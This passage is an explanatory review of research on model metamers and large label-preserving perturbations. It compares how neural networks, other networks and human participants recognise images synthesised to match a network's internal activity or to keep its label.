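Attacks with a size limit only explore images close to the original. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) removed the limit in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In the study of colour, metamers are physically different lights that look identical to people. A model metamer is an image that produces almost the same activity as another image in a chosen layer of a network.

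To make one, the researchers recorded a layer's activity, A, for a photograph. They then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels over 24,000 steps to minimise

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A′ is the layer's activity for the adjusted image. They kept the result only if the match was far better than for random pairs of images and the network gave it the photograph's label. In these networks, a match at one layer carries through to all later layers, since each works only with what the earlier ones pass on.

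Early layers preserve most of the detail in an image, so their metamers closely resemble the photograph. Later layers discard more, so many different images can produce the same activity in them. If a network discarded only detail that people don't need to recognise an object, people would still recognise the object in the later layers' metamers.

About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, then a mask, and chose among 16 categories. They recognised metamers from early layers well, but their accuracy fell from layer to layer and was close to chance (6.25%) by the last one. The networks recognised the same images as easily as the original photographs. All ten standard networks showed this pattern, including five trained on larger image collections.

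Many of the late-layer metamers looked like noise. People's confusion matrices for them had no reliable structure, so their mistakes didn't lean toward any particular class. These images show a large difference between people and networks, but no shared confusions.

Feather and colleagues tested several possible reasons why people couldn't recognise the networks' late-layer metamers. Networks trained without labels had the same problem, so labels aren't the cause. Networks trained to rely less on texture did no better. Two speech-recognition networks also produced late-layer metamers that people couldn't understand, so the problem isn't limited to vision.

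Adversarial training made networks' metamers significantly more recognisable to people, while training with random noise of the same size did not. But people still didn't fully recognise the late-layer metamers of any adversarially trained network, and they chose among only 16 categories, which makes recognition look better than it is.

Adversarial training thus made networks more like people in this study and less like people in the digit experiments. These results are compatible because the digit experiments tested the final label for images close to the original, while metamers test the network's internal layers. A network that keeps the same label over too large a distance from the original must mislabel some of those images, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that this implies nothing about its internal layers.

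### Whether other networks recognise the metamers

A metamer that people can't recognise might still be recognisable to other networks. If all networks discarded the same information, they would classify each other's metamers correctly, and only people would fail to recognise them. Feather and colleagues tested this by presenting each network's metamers to all the others.

Other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers from many vision networks, how well people recognised a layer's metamers correlated strongly with how well other networks did. Much of the mismatch is therefore model-specific, because the metamers alter something that one network ignores but that both people and other networks rely on.

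Part of the correlation is unsurprising, since early-layer metamers resemble photographs and late-layer ones often resemble noise, which any observer would find harder to recognise. But the pattern also held in comparisons between different kinds of network. Both people and other networks recognised metamers from robust networks more often. If adversarial training had only replaced one network's peculiarities with new ones, other networks would not have recognised its metamers more often.

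People might have idiosyncrasies of this kind too, as Kriegeskorte suggested. But Feather and colleagues argue that these idiosyncrasies are not inevitable in a system that recognises objects, because changes to training and design greatly reduced them in networks.

Generating images to match several networks at once should cancel out the peculiarities of each network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) did this and obtained natural-looking, recognisable images from late layers of convolutional networks. However, groups of standard vision transformers produced images that were neither natural-looking nor recognisable, and groups of robust ones produced natural-looking images that still scored low on recognisability. Transformers may therefore share some invariances that other observers lack.

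### Large perturbations that keep the label

Researchers can also search directly for the largest change that a network tolerates. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) did this for 77 output units of a robust ResNet-50, moving images as far as possible from a reference picture while the unit continued to respond. This measures a unit's tolerance more precisely than fixed changes such as rotations do.

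Ali Borji's *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, from July 2026, applies a similar idea to a network's final label. The attack reverses two parts of PGD. Each step makes the network more confident in the correct class, and the projection keeps the image at least a set distance from the original. Borji first proposed the attack in a 2022 paper of the same name, but didn't measure how well people would do on the images.

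The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures altered so that a ResNet-18's classification stays the same. VGG-11 is an independently trained network of a different design. For the noise column, Borji added random noise of the same L2 size to each picture.

| L2 distance | ResNet-18 (attacked) | VGG-11 | VGG-11, random noise | Five people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 96.5% | 54% | 88% |
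| 5 | 100% | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| 8 | 100% | 64% | 15% | 37% |
| 16 | 100% | 48.5% | 14.5% | 8% |

A distance of 16 changes a typical colour value by about 74 levels. The attack keeps ResNet-18 at 100% accuracy by design, so the other columns are more informative. At the largest distance, VGG-11 classified only about half the pictures correctly, but random noise reduced accuracy far more. Borji explains that the attack must preserve whatever supports the correct label in ResNet-18, and some of this also helps VGG-11, while random noise degrades everything.

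ResNet-18's perfect score doesn't mean that it ignores large changes in general. Random noise of the same size would probably change its prediction too, given how badly VGG-11 did. At large distances, the attack may be replacing the visible object with new patterns that ResNet-18 assigns to the same class, like those in evolved fooling images.

The human results come from a pilot in which five people gave 260 usable answers. The 8% in the last row is one correct answer out of 12. At the two largest distances, people chose "cannot tell" for about 80% of the pictures, so they usually failed to recognize the object rather than mistaking it for another. They did equally badly with random noise, and the sample is too small to show whether the attack affects people differently from noise.

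Most of the evidence for a gap between people and the network therefore comes from stand-in models. VGG-11 failed to recognise the pictures, but another network's failure is weak evidence about people. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, may be a better stand-in, since models of this type made comparatively human-like errors on distorted photographs. Its accuracy fell to 24% on CIFAR-10 and 33% on ten ImageNet classes at the largest distances. With random noise of equal size, CLIP was right on 61% of the ImageNet pictures, so the attack reduced its accuracy more than noise did, the opposite of the CIFAR-10 result.

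The altered images also transferred less well as the pictures became more complex. A second network kept the original label for about 97% of digits, 36% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 10% of ImageNet pictures. Larger changes don't explain the drop from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, because a typical colour value changed by about 55 levels in CIFAR-10 pictures and 40 in ImageNet pictures. An altered digit that keeps one network's label seems to stay recognisable to other observers as well, but what remains in an altered photograph is mostly specific to the attacked network.

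Reliance on texture doesn't seem to be the main reason. The attack removed texture much faster than outlines, so a network that relies more on shape should have coped better. Borji tested a vision transformer to check this, and it did worse than a second convolutional network.

### Why small and large changes need separate tests

A network passes the test for small changes if it labels as "cat" every image that people can't tell apart from a particular photograph of a cat. It passes the metamer test if people recognise a cat in every image that the network treats as equivalent to that photograph. A network can pass the first test and fail the second, because the images it treats as equivalent may include every image that looks like the cat and also many that look like noise to people.

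Feather and colleagues compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted ordinary attacks about equally well. One avoided a common distortion from shrinking an image inside the network, and the other had a first stage modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex. People recognised the first network's metamers far more often, mainly those from its middle layers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness didn't significantly predict how well people recognised the final-layer metamers (correlation 0.31).

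The large-perturbation attack gave a similar result. Under an ordinary attack, an adversarially trained network kept 45% accuracy, while an undefended one had 0%. Borji's reverse attack succeeded on every picture against both networks.
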